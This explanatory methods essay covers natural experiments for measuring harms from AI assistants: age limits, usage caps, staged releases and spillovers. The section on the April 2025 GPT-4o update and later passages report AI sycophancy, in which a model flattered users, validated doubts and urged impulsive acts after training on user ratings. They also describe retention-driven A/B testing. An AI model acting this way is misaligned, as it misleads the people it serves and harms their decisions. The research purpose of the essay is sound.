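Someone who turned 18 yesterday has had one day of legal access. Car crashes can follow drinking within hours, so they jump at 21, but Bacolod and colleagues accept that their design can't capture alcohol's long-term effects. Dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop. If each month of access adds 0.1 points to a dependence score, the score doesn't jump at 18, but from then on it rises with age by an extra 0.1 points a month. A researcher can estimate that change in slope, but graduating or leaving home could also cause it.

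Studying a rule when it first takes effect doesn't solve this. A Character.AI user who was a month short of 18 in November 2025 lost the chats for only a month. Users who were 15 lost them for years, but they were too far from the cutoff to compare with adults. In the first years, many of the people below the age limit are also former users, so the comparison partly measures withdrawal, as the Stanford deactivation experiment did. Barnes and colleagues expect that Australia's law may do more for children who have not yet started using social media, and those children will take years to reach 16.

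Limits based on school grade have an advantage, because the two New York children born a day apart live under different rules for a whole school year. Some slow effects could appear in that time if the difference in AI use were larger.

### Comparing jumps before and after a rule

Any effects of other rights gained at 18 were already present before the assistant had an age limit, so a researcher can estimate the jump at 18 in a year before the rule and subtract it from the jump at 18 afterwards. The figures below are invented, for an assistant whose maker barred minors from using it in 2025.

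| Measure | Just under 18 | Just over 18 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score, 2024 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Depression score, 2026 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 0.8 |
| Minutes a day, 2024 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Minutes a day, 2026 | 4 | 15 | 11 |

Using 2026 alone, the researcher would estimate 0.8 / 11 = 0.07 points per minute. Subtracting the earlier jumps lowers the estimate to (0.8 − 0.3) / (11 − 1) = 0.05 points per minute. It also adds the earlier survey's noise, so the margin of error on the numerator grows by about 40% if the two surveys are the same size.

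Barnes and colleagues also analysed changes since before the law for one of their two outcomes, the time each adolescent spent on social media. This removes any stable difference between people on either side of 16. The estimate was −0.35 on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −1.65 to 0.96, which is still too imprecise to be useful. For the other outcome, daily use, they compared only the answers given after the law.

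Subtracting the earlier year's jump at 18 from the later year's works only if turning 18 would otherwise have had the same effect in both years. It doesn't correct for the influence of friends, false ages or slow harms, and it fails if a second rule takes effect at the same age between the two years. This has already happened with AI. Character.AI closed its chats to minors in November 2025, and California's law and ChatGPT's age prediction followed within about two months. In California, comparing the jumps at 18 in 2024 and 2026 would measure the combined effect of all three.

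A country without the rule could provide the comparison instead. Character.AI restricted use in the United States first and then in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. But eSafety's guide gives the same November date for Australia, so any delay there was too short to use. The jump at the age limit before this restriction therefore has to be estimated from surveys or chat records that predate November 2025 and include exact birth dates.

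## Feature gates, usage caps and model updates

Age limits affect people near one birthday, but AI companies also change what their adult users get, often several times a year. They cap free messages, sell larger allowances, release features in some countries before others and replace the default model. Some of these changes alter people's dose for reasons unrelated to them, but others mostly sort people by how much they want to use the assistant.

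| Product rule | What to compare | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Message cap | People who often reached the cap and lighter users, before and after the company raises it | The company, or researchers with donated chat histories |
| Paid tier | People who got a random offer of a free subscription and people who didn't | The company, or researchers who buy the subscriptions |
| Release by country | The same weeks in countries with and without the feature | Anyone with surveys or public posts from both |
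| Release by account | Accounts that got the feature early and accounts still waiting | The company, unless users can see and report whether they have it |
| Memory switched on by date | Changes among users who got memory and among users elsewhere who didn't | The company, or researchers whose survey was already running |
| New default model | Heavy and light users, before and after | The company, or researchers whose survey was already running |

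Access to a chatbot's memory feature can depend on date, country and subscription tier at once. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first only for paying users outside the EU, Britain and a few other European countries. A comparison of subscribers with free users would be confounded because subscribers chose to pay. Comparing American with British subscribers would avoid that problem, but a researcher would need surveys from both countries that began before the release.

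### Why a message cap is a poor cutoff

Suppose an assistant's free plan allows 40 messages a day. People choose how many messages to send, so comparing those who sent 39 with those who reached 40 is different from comparing people just below and just above an age limit, who can't choose their birth date.

| Messages sent yesterday | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 500 | 490 | 480 | 2,300 |

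Judging by the trend, about 470 people would have stopped at 40 messages anyway, and the other 1,830 wanted to continue. If those 1,830 average 56 on a loneliness scale and everyone else averages 50, the group at the cap averages 54.8. Loneliness then appears to jump by almost 5 points at the fortieth message, even if the assistant has no effect on anyone.

In practice, some of the heaviest users will have switched from the free plan to a subscription, and whether they did so depends on their income as well as their loneliness. Others will see a warning that five messages remain and save them for the evening.

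Economists call this kind of pile-up bunching, and they test for it before they trust a cutoff. They fit a smooth curve to the number of people at each value of the running variable and check whether the numbers near the cutoff depart from it. Justin McCrary's widely used 2008 version fits a separate curve on each side of the cutoff and tests for a gap between the two. A message cap will nearly always fail because the cap itself causes bunching. Passing the test doesn't prove that a cutoff is good, since equal numbers of people might have moved across it in each direction.

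The pile does show how many people the cap holds back, which helps researchers plan a better study. If the company raises the cap to 80, those 1,830 people can get a larger dose, while people who send 20 messages a day are unaffected. Researchers can then compare how outcomes change in the two groups. They should assign people to groups based on several months of use, because someone who hit the cap during one bad week will probably chat less and feel better soon after, whatever the company does.

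### A change in slope

Some rules change how fast the dose rises without making it jump. Imagine a company that gives every account 20 messages a day for its first twelve months and then adds 2 to the daily allowance for each further month. Average use is level up to twelve months. After that it climbs by 1 message a month, because many people don't use their whole allowance. A dependence score rises with account age by 0.02 points a month before the twelve-month mark and by 0.05 points a month after it. The estimated effect is the change in the outcome's slope divided by the change in the dose's slope:

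(0.05 − 0.02) / (1 − 0) = 0.03 points per daily message

This is a regression kink design. It requires that nothing else changes the slope at twelve months, which would be doubtful if annual subscriptions came up for renewal then. Estimating a change in slope also takes even more data than estimating a jump. Halving the width of the window multiplies the margin of error by about 1.4 for a jump and about 2.8 for a change in slope.

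A company that charges for each message beyond a free allowance also creates a kink, this time in the price. That kink has the same flaw as the cap, because users choose which side of it to be on.

### Change.org's staged release

A staged release is more useful, if the company sets the dates and users can't get access early. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studied a staged release on the petition website Change.org. In 2023 the site added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Writers in the United States, Great Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October, eleven weeks before writers in Australia.

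The researchers used difference-in-differences, as the studies of Italy's ban did. They measured how petitions in the three countries changed from the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool to the eleven weeks of full access, then subtracted the change in Australia. The two periods covered about 279,000 petitions. Trends in Australia and the other countries were parallel before the release, and the company kept the same model and prompt throughout the eleven weeks, so the treatment did not change.

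| Measure | Usual level | Effect of access (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (47 to 60) |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.056 (0.049 to 0.063) |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | About 35% | −2.5 points (−6.4 to 1.3) |

Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to be better written and more persuasive, but they were no more likely to receive a comment or reach ten signatures. The same pattern held among people who wrote petitions both before and after the release, so a change in who was writing doesn't explain it.

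These are intention-to-treat effects. Corpus and colleagues built a classifier to recognise the tool's output and estimated that writers with access used it for just over half of their petitions. If the tool affected only those petitions, its effect on their chance of receiving a comment was about −5 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −13 to 3.

The main weakness is that Australia was the only country in the main comparison without the tool. Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament on 14 October 2023, during the eleven weeks, and a national campaign could change which petitions people write and comment on. The campaign could hardly explain why petitions elsewhere became 50% longer, but it could plausibly change the share with a comment by 2 or 3 percentage points. Adding New Zealand and India as comparison countries gave consistent results, which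 helps, although New Zealand held a general election on the day of the referendum.

The increase in similarity would be hard to detect today. Once writers everywhere have the tool, petitions everywhere resemble each other more, and there is no place without the tool to compare them with, as in Rose's example of a country where everyone smokes.

Change.org had also run a randomised test for 26 weeks before the full release. The outside researchers had to leave out those weeks because they didn't know which users had the tool. The company presumably knew, so it could have made a better comparison than the published one.

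Staggered adoption dates are less useful when users choose their own. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 programmers who began using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, in different months. In the month they adopted it, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. But a programmer may install the agent because a new project needs an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu describe their estimates as associations.

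### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For a few days in April 2025, OpenAI exposed ChatGPT's users to much more flattery than usual. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates, and The Decoder (2025) reports the order in which users got the older version back.

| Date in 2025 | Version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Until 24 April | The version from late March |
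| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | The new version, for a growing share of users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | The new version for everyone |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | The new version with revised instructions |
| Monday 28 and Tuesday 29 April | A gradual return to the March version, for free users first |

OpenAI said the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

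The problem came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

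OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. The users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the update based on those results and later called this "the wrong call".

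The quickest remedy was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A user known as Pliny compared the two versions and found that the earlier prompt instructed the model to match the user's tone, while the revised one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Fortune, 2025).

Even the full reversal didn't reduce the dose of sycophancy to zero. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the March version was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. A before-and-after study would therefore compare a very sycophantic model with a fairly sycophantic one.

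### What a study of those days could have found

The update has several advantages as a natural experiment. It reached people whether or not they wanted flattery, few knew in advance what would change, and OpenAI soon reversed it. A slow trend could not easily explain an effect that rose on Friday and faded by Wednesday.

However, mood would have changed anyway, because the new version was fully in place over a weekend and was removed as people went back to work. Comparison with other weekends would help, but on that Monday Spain and Portugal lost electricity and Canada held an election, which could also have affected mood. By Sunday, users were also mocking the model online, and a person who has read those jokes may discount its praise.

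The extra dose was also small. Ben, the invented student, raises twenty matters a week in which he is in the wrong. If the update raised the rate at which his assistant sided with him from 50% to 70%, it wrongly sided with him about two more times in four days. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, twelve sycophantic conversations over three weeks moved people's attitudes by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Four days might be enough to change whether someone sends an angry message or resigns from a job, but probably not to make many people dependent.

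No published study appears to have measured users' well-being, opinions or decisions across those days. The closest evidence is the company's A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. If so, more flattery caused more use, although the size of the effect isn't public. Coming back daily could reflect dependence or a more useful product.

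Researchers have studied what people post around other updates. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional support from ChatGPT, or attachment to it, began to rise on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in May 2024, shortly after the original GPT-4o came out. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined a forum for people with AI companions around August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Posts reacting to model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations, and posts sharing pictures, songs and other creations fell by 0.69. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched each review of Character.AI to the app version available at the time, but did not follow individual reviewers across versions.

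An update can change who posts as well as how people feel. A happy user who shares companion photos in July may say nothing in August, while an angry user posts for the first time. The forum then looks more distressed even if no one's distress has changed. Forum studies are better evidence of how fast people notice an update than of how it affects their distress. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Reddit reactions in roughly the first nine days after GPT-5's release correlated at 0.78 with the results for the full period.

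The August replacement lasted much longer than the April update, so it is better for studying harms that develop slowly. It lowered the dose of sycophancy without removing it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and some users went back to the older model through the settings, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of affirmation.

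### Comparing heavy and light users

When a new model replaces the old one for everyone at once, light users still get less of it than heavy users. Let Dᵢ be the number of messages that person i sent per day before the update, and let Postₜ be 1 after the update and 0 before it. The usual regression is

Yᵢₜ = θₜ + ηᵢ + β(Dᵢ × Postₜ) + vᵢₜ

As in the Copilot study, the terms for each person (ηᵢ) and each date (θₜ) remove permanent differences between people and anything that affects everyone at once, and vᵢₜ is whatever remains. The slope β is the additional change in the outcome for each additional daily message. The dose must be measured before the update, because the update may change how much people chat.

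*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the release of ChatGPT. The dose was the share of a course's final grade that came from unsupervised work students could do with AI, such as essays and take-home problems. If students were substituting AI for their own effort, grades should have risen more in courses with a larger share of such work.

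Across 72,730 course offerings from 2016 to 2025, the researchers found no robust effect on grades, and they could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a 4-point scale. The main complication was the pandemic, which had moved courses towards take-home work and probably made grading more lenient. Both changes were still fading when ChatGPT arrived. The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero assuming the pandemic's effects were temporary, and slightly positive assuming they were permanent. Instructors were reducing the share of take-home work, so the dose was changing during the study. This comparison also cannot detect an effect that is the same in every course, as would happen if students who rely on ChatGPT for homework learned less and did worse in all their exams.

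### The stronger parallel-trends condition

Ordinary difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that all groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that this assumption isn't enough for comparing heavy users with light users. In the invented figures below, an update makes one company's assistant more sycophantic, and the outcome is how certain people are, from 0 to 100, that they were right in a recent quarrel.

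| Group | Change without the update | Effect of the update at 10 messages a day | Effect of the update at 40 messages a day | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a rival assistant | +1 | – | – | +1 |
| Light users (10 messages) | +1 | +6 | +12 | +7 |
| Heavy users (40 messages) | +1 | +1 | +4 | +5 |

Parallel trends hold because every group would have changed by 1 point without the update. Subtracting the change among users of a rival company's assistant therefore gives the right effect for each group at its own dose, 6 points for light users and 4 for heavy users. This comparison is possible even if everyone uses AI, because the rival's users don't get the update.

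Heavy users' certainty rose by 2 points less than light users' did, so a researcher might conclude that more messages make the update less harmful. In fact, going from 10 to 40 messages raises its effect by 6 points among light users and by 3 among heavy users. The comparison gets the sign wrong because heavy users are less susceptible, perhaps because they have learned to ignore praise. The 2-point gap has two parts:

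−2 = (4 − 1) + (1 − 6)

The first bracket is the effect of the additional messages on heavy users. The second is the difference between the groups' responses to the *same* ten messages, which Callaway and colleagues call selection bias.

Their stronger condition, strong parallel trends, rules this out on average:

E[Yₜ(d) − Yₜ₋₁(0)] = E[Yₜ(d) − Yₜ₋₁(0) | D = d]

Here dose 0 means not getting the update. The people who had dose d must have changed by as much as the whole population would have at that dose. In the example, if the company has equal numbers of light and heavy users, sending ten messages a day would have changed light users by 7 points and heavy users by 2, an average of 4.5. The people who did send ten messages a day changed by 7, so the condition fails.

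Plotting the groups' outcomes for the months before the update can't distinguish the two conditions, because nobody had received the update yet. Researchers often take parallel lines in such a plot as reassurance, and in this example the lines would be perfectly parallel.

A single slope also doesn't show the shape of the dose-response curve. Callaway and colleagues reanalysed a 1983 reform of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, which ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs. Hospitals' use of capital relative to labour rose by about 18%, roughly one and a half times the rise implied by the usual regression. The estimated response was large among hospitals with low exposure to the reform and slightly negative at most higher exposures. This pattern might reflect a step followed by a flat curve, or differences in how hospitals responded.

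Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows that when groups start treatment at different times, the usual coefficient mixes the effect of being treated at all with how the effect changes with dose among the treated. The mix depends partly on how many people have not yet been treated. Yu recommends reporting the two separately, which matters for harms that might come mostly from the first few minutes of use.

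These methods start from a group with no treatment, but ChatGPT's users already had a sycophantic model in March. *Difference-in-Differences for Continuous Treatments and Instruments with Stayers* (de Chaisemartin, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues, 2022) develops a method for cases where everyone already has some dose. It compares people whose dose changes with people who started at the same dose and stayed there. For the April update, the stayers might be subscribers who encountered as much flattery as other users in March and whose exposure didn't change, for instance because they asked for less personal advice that weekend. Finding them would require chat records from both months, and a drop in requests for advice may itself be a sign that someone's life has changed, which could bias the comparison.

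### Holding some accounts back

A company can avoid most of these assumptions by keeping a random group of accounts on the old version for several months. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, so keeping one in a thousand on the old version would give a group of 500,000 people. If 5% of that group and 5% of an equally large comparison group answered a survey, the company could detect a difference of about 0.025 standard deviations, an eighth the size of the effects in the three-week sycophancy trial.

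A holdout study differs from an ordinary A/B test mainly in its length and the outcomes it measures. OpenAI's tests measured ratings, preferences and usage. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* points out that a company that releases only the updates that bring users back in effect trains its models for retention. A holdout study could instead measure loneliness, users' performance without the assistant, or their regret over decisions they discussed with it.

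The survey should go to everyone in both groups, including people who have stopped using the assistant. If the new version makes people return more often, an in-app survey will reach a larger share of occasional users in the new-version group than in the old-version group, and the two sets of respondents will no longer be comparable.

A holdout group kept on the old model still uses an assistant, so comparing it with updated users measures the effect of the update, not of AI use as a whole. Its members may also switch to a competitor as their model becomes outdated, and a company could hardly withhold a safety fix for a study. Withholding one feature, such as memory, would be easier to sustain.

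To check the company's summary of the result, outsiders would need the rule that assigned accounts, a list of every account assigned, and a record of the planned outcomes, dated before the study began. Counting the accounts can expose some problems. If the company assigned 500,000 accounts to each group but its data contain 500,000 and 490,000, then 10,000 accounts are missing from one group, and the groups may no longer be alike.

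They would also need a daily record of the model and system prompt that each account received, because a model's name isn't a reliable guide to its behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-5 through its API in October 2025 and found the reverse of the balance of good and bad behaviour that another team had found in August, though GPT-4o's results had hardly changed.

Finally, outsiders would need to know about every holdout study a company had run, because the company could otherwise publish only the reassuring ones. Legal demands may reveal some old tests. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Those records might include the A/B test from April 2025, but investigators might not make them public, and it is too late for OpenAI to survey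 the testers during the week of the test.

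## When other people's use changes the effect

In a holdout study, some people stay on the old model while nearly all their friends and colleagues get the new one. If the new model made people quicker to take offence, the holdout group would have to deal with those people just as everyone else does, so comparing the two groups would miss that part of the harm. Most surveys, trials and age-limit studies also miss this kind of harm, because they compare people who live among the same users.

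### Own dose and average dose

Let Y again be a person's outcome, d their own dose and a the average dose of the people around them. The simplest model adds the two effects:

Y = α + βd + γa + ε

Here β is the effect of one more minute of a person's own use, and γ is the effect of one more minute of use by everyone around them. If everyone in a town uses an assistant for one more minute, the average outcome changes by β + γ.

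Within one town, everyone has nearly the same a. A survey without confounding therefore finds a slope of β, and γa only shifts the general level, where nobody can tell it apart from α. Randomising people's minutes doesn't help, because the participants still share the same a. This is Rose's problem, with other people's use as the exposure that doesn't vary.

In the invented examples below, people use an assistant for 30 minutes a day on average, and the outcome is a loneliness score from 0 to 100.

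| Own minute (β) | Others' minute (γ) | Effect of a person's own 30 minutes | Effect of everyone's 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.2 | +3 | +9 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +3 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +6 |
| −0.1 | +0.2 | −3 | +3 |

In a town with β = +0.1, the survey slope and the trial result would be the same whether mass adoption had added 9 points of loneliness or none. With β = −0.1 and γ = +0.2, the assistant keeps each user company but leaves everybody with fewer people to talk to. Researchers there would correctly find that heavy users are less lonely than light users, even though the town would be less lonely if nobody had an assistant.

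Comparing towns can reveal this. With the same β and γ, a town that averages 50 minutes would be 4 points lonelier than one that averages 10, even though heavy users are less lonely than light users in both towns.

### Local and global interventions

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes this distinction for social media, where researchers have run many more trials than they have for AI. A local intervention gets one person to quit while their friends carry on. A global intervention gets everybody to quit. If Yᵢ is person i's outcome, the two estimands are

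local effect = average of Yᵢ(only i is asked to quit) − Yᵢ(nobody is asked)

global effect = average of Yᵢ(everyone is asked to quit) − Yᵢ(nobody is asked)

If everyone complies, these equal −βd and −(β + γ)d for a person with the average dose. Felton compares the local case to one smoker quitting in a cramped apartment building full of smokers. The quitter's lungs benefit, but the neighbours' smoke still comes in.

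A trial can be valid and still measure only the local effect. Suppose researchers recruit one pupil from each of several hundred schools. The participants never meet, so one participant's assignment doesn't affect another participant, and the usual statistical assumption of no interference holds within the sample. But each participant still spends the day with classmates who use the product.

Felton describes four ways in which other people's use could reach someone who has quit, and each has a plausible counterpart for AI assistants.

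Someone who gives up social media still sees posts that friends show them. Similarly, a person who has never used an assistant might ask a friend whether to leave a job, and the friend might ask ChatGPT and pass on the answer. Changes in opinion can also spread this way. If a chatbot moves each user by 10 points, and each user then moves two friends by 2 points each, the total movement is 14 points per user. A trial that used those friends as its control group would find an effect of only 8 points, because the friends had also moved by 2.

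Mental states can spread between people, for example when friends dwell on their worries together. When someone consults a sycophantic chatbot about a quarrel, the person harmed most may be the other party. In the experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues described earlier, people who consulted a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to apologise. A survey of chatbot users would miss the effect on the people they had quarrelled with.

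Abstainers may also be excluded because their friends now socialise online. With assistants, someone who quits could regain only part of the lost contact, because their friends would still take questions to an assistant. Suppose two friends each used to ask the other for help five times a week, but now ask only twice and take the rest to an assistant. They have four such conversations a week, and would have seven if one of them quit the assistant and ten if both did. A trial that removes one person's assistant would measure a gain of three conversations out of a possible six. The Stanford deactivation experiment may have understated the effect on loneliness for this reason, since most participants' friends presumably kept their assistants.

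Institutions adapt as well. News outlets may publish more negative stories because those spread on social media, and people who have quit social media will read them too. Universities have begun to replace take-home essays with exams, including for students who never used ChatGPT. If assistants make a political argument common, journalists and politicians will start answering it, and people who have never asked an assistant about politics will hear both the argument and the replies. Adaptation can also protect people, as when public pressure makes companies remove harmful content. Trials can hardly measure these effects, because a large part of a country would have to stop using the technology.

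For assistants, these are hypotheses, and some of them may turn out to be negligible.

### The argument from small effects

The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since about 2012. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others blame smartphones and social media for much of this. Critics, including the psychologists Candice Odgers and Christopher Ferguson, reply that the evidence from individuals doesn't support such a large claim. They argue that if social media were the main cause, people who quit should feel much better, and heavy users should be much worse off than light users.

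The measured effects of quitting are modest. In a trial of about 35,000 people, leaving Facebook improved emotional well-being by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025). Ferguson told Reason (2025) that the trial found "no reliable evidence" that cutting back improves mental health, and that results from the six weeks before the 2020 US election reveal little about ordinary life. Ferguson's analysis of 27 studies found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.197.

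In a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and Zachary Rausch object that this average mixes very different experiments. Other researchers reanalysed the same studies and found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse (by 0.175), while longer breaks made them feel better (by 0.156). Haidt and Rausch prefer an analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, which found improvements of 0.19 in depression and 0.22 in well-being.

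They also argue that an effect of 0.22 standard deviations is not small. On a common well-being scale, the average is about 51, the standard deviation is about 7, and a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people are below 41. Raising everyone by 0.22 standard deviations, or 1.5 points, reduces that share to 5.0%, so depression falls by about a third. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the unhappiest people gain as much as everyone else and that the gain lasts. If most of the benefit went to people near the average, the share below 41 would barely change.

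That calculation doesn't depend on spillovers, but the critics' argument that small trial effects mean small population harms does. The critics must assume that other people's use does little harm to someone who abstains, so that quitting alone is about as good as living where nobody uses social media. They must also assume that a few weeks' break undoes whatever years of use have done. Felton points out that critics seldom state these assumptions.

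Haidt's side also has to assume that much of the harm comes from spillovers and lasting damage. If teenagers' average mental health has fallen by 0.30 standard deviations and quitting recovers 0.06, spillovers and lasting damage would have to account for the other 0.24, four times the measured effect. Felton's distinction shows that this is possible, but almost any trial result would be compatible with it, so large spillovers need separate evidence. Felton defends the social media hypothesis only against the argument from small effects and doesn't endorse it outright.

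Regional differences are another difficulty for the spillover hypothesis. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) ask in *World Happiness Report 2026* why young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults' outside North America and Western Europe, although social media is equally common there. Spillovers might depend on local culture, but that would need evidence.

The same dispute could easily arise over AI. The emulated trial compared frequent AI users with other people, so it would have found the same gap in depression scores even if widespread AI use had raised everyone's score by one point.

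### Collective traps

The best evidence that other people's use can harm abstainers comes from an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked how much money the students would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would draw a random price and actually offer it to students who had asked for that much or less. They then asked about situations in which other students would quit too.

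| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users need if the researchers also ask other participants on campus to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would *pay* for all participants on campus to quit, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 to its average user as long as everyone else has it, yet that user would be $24 better off if nobody on campus did. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than nobody having it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer that it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the journal article on the experiment, concludes that the usual way of measuring consumers' benefit gets the sign wrong for these platforms.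 Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would pay something to have it switched off.

It is harder to tell from these amounts how many people would abolish the platforms for good. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some may want everyone to take a four-week break but still want TikTok back afterwards. The experiment also measured what students wanted, which may differ from how they would have felt during a break.

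In a similar experiment on AI, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading assistant, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents offered about $11 more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did, an increase of more than 60%. The researchers told some parents about a field experiment in which pupils who had used GPT later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but they offered just as much for the subscription. They were also more likely to prefer a world where no students could use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

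Each parent answered for several levels of adoption in a row, which may have nudged them to give a different amount for each. Follow-up experiments found no sign that higher adoption made parents think better of the product, so fear of their child falling behind is the more likely explanation for the higher demand. The study shows that other people's use raises demand, but it doesn't show that their use harms children.

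If other people's use raises a person's own use, the effect of an intervention on a whole group can also grow. Suppose that whenever classmates' use falls by 10 percentage points, a pupil's own chance of using AI falls by 3 points. A school rule that directly stops 10% of pupils from using AI would eventually reduce use by about 14 points, or 10 / (1 − 0.3). A trial that randomised scattered individuals would measure only the direct 10-point reduction.

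### Randomising whole schools or towns

To estimate β + γ, researchers can assign whole groups instead of individuals. In a cluster-randomised trial, they randomly choose which schools give up the product and compare average outcomes between schools. This works if pupils affect each other within a school but not across schools.

Felton cites one such trial, by Nicholas Kuipers, Deni Irvani and Saiful Mujani, as suggestive evidence that people benefit more when those around them quit social media too. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) apparently describes the same trial, with 1,502 users in 30 Indonesian provincial capitals. Only about 33% of the other people in each cluster complied. If everyone else's quitting would add 0.3 standard deviations to a person's benefit, and the added benefit is proportional to the share who quit, a trial with that much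 compliance would show an added benefit of only about 0.1 standard deviations.

Precision is the main cost. Pupils in the same school resemble each other, so a second pupil adds less information than a second school. With n pupils in total, m per school, and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lying between schools, the trial is about as precise as an individually randomised trial with

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

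people. Take 20 schools of 500 pupils and a ρ of 0.05. The 10,000 pupils are worth about 385, and the trial can reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 if the researchers had randomised individuals. Doubling the number of pupils per school raises 385 to only 393. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 160 schools.

With very few clusters, even a very large effect can't be convincing. There are 20 ways to choose three towns out of six. If the treatment did nothing, the three treated towns would still have the three best results one time in 20, and the three worst equally often, so a two-sided test based on all 20 possible assignments can never give a p-value below 0.10.

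Assigning access by cluster also doesn't fully separate users from non-users, because pupils have friends at other schools and can use an assistant at home. Newspapers, employers and universities don't change because one school does, so a school-level trial falls somewhere between a local and a fully global intervention.

### Varying the share who stop

A cluster trial gives the total effect but can't separate β from γ. A saturation design, a kind of two-stage trial, can separate them. Researchers first randomise the share of pupils in each school who will stop using the assistant, then randomise which pupils those are. The figures below use β = −0.1 and γ = +0.2, and assume that everyone who continues uses the assistant for 30 minutes a day.

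| Share of pupils who stop | Loneliness of those who continue | Loneliness of those who stop | School average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | – | 43 |
| One third | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| Two thirds | 39 | 42 | 41 |
| All | – | 40 | 40 |

Pupils in a school where everyone stops using their assistant are 3 points less lonely than pupils in a school where nobody stops. The pupils who continue also get 2 points less lonely each time another third of their school stops. Within any school, though, the pupils who stop are 3 points lonelier than those who continue. Researchers running an ordinary trial would report only this difference and might reasonably advise people to keep their assistant.

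Testing intermediate shares can also show whether the effect is proportional to the share of students who stop using AI. Perhaps little changes until most of a friendship group has stopped, in which case a trial with low compliance would find no spillover. Each additional share divides the schools into smaller groups, though, so this design needs even more schools than a simple cluster trial.

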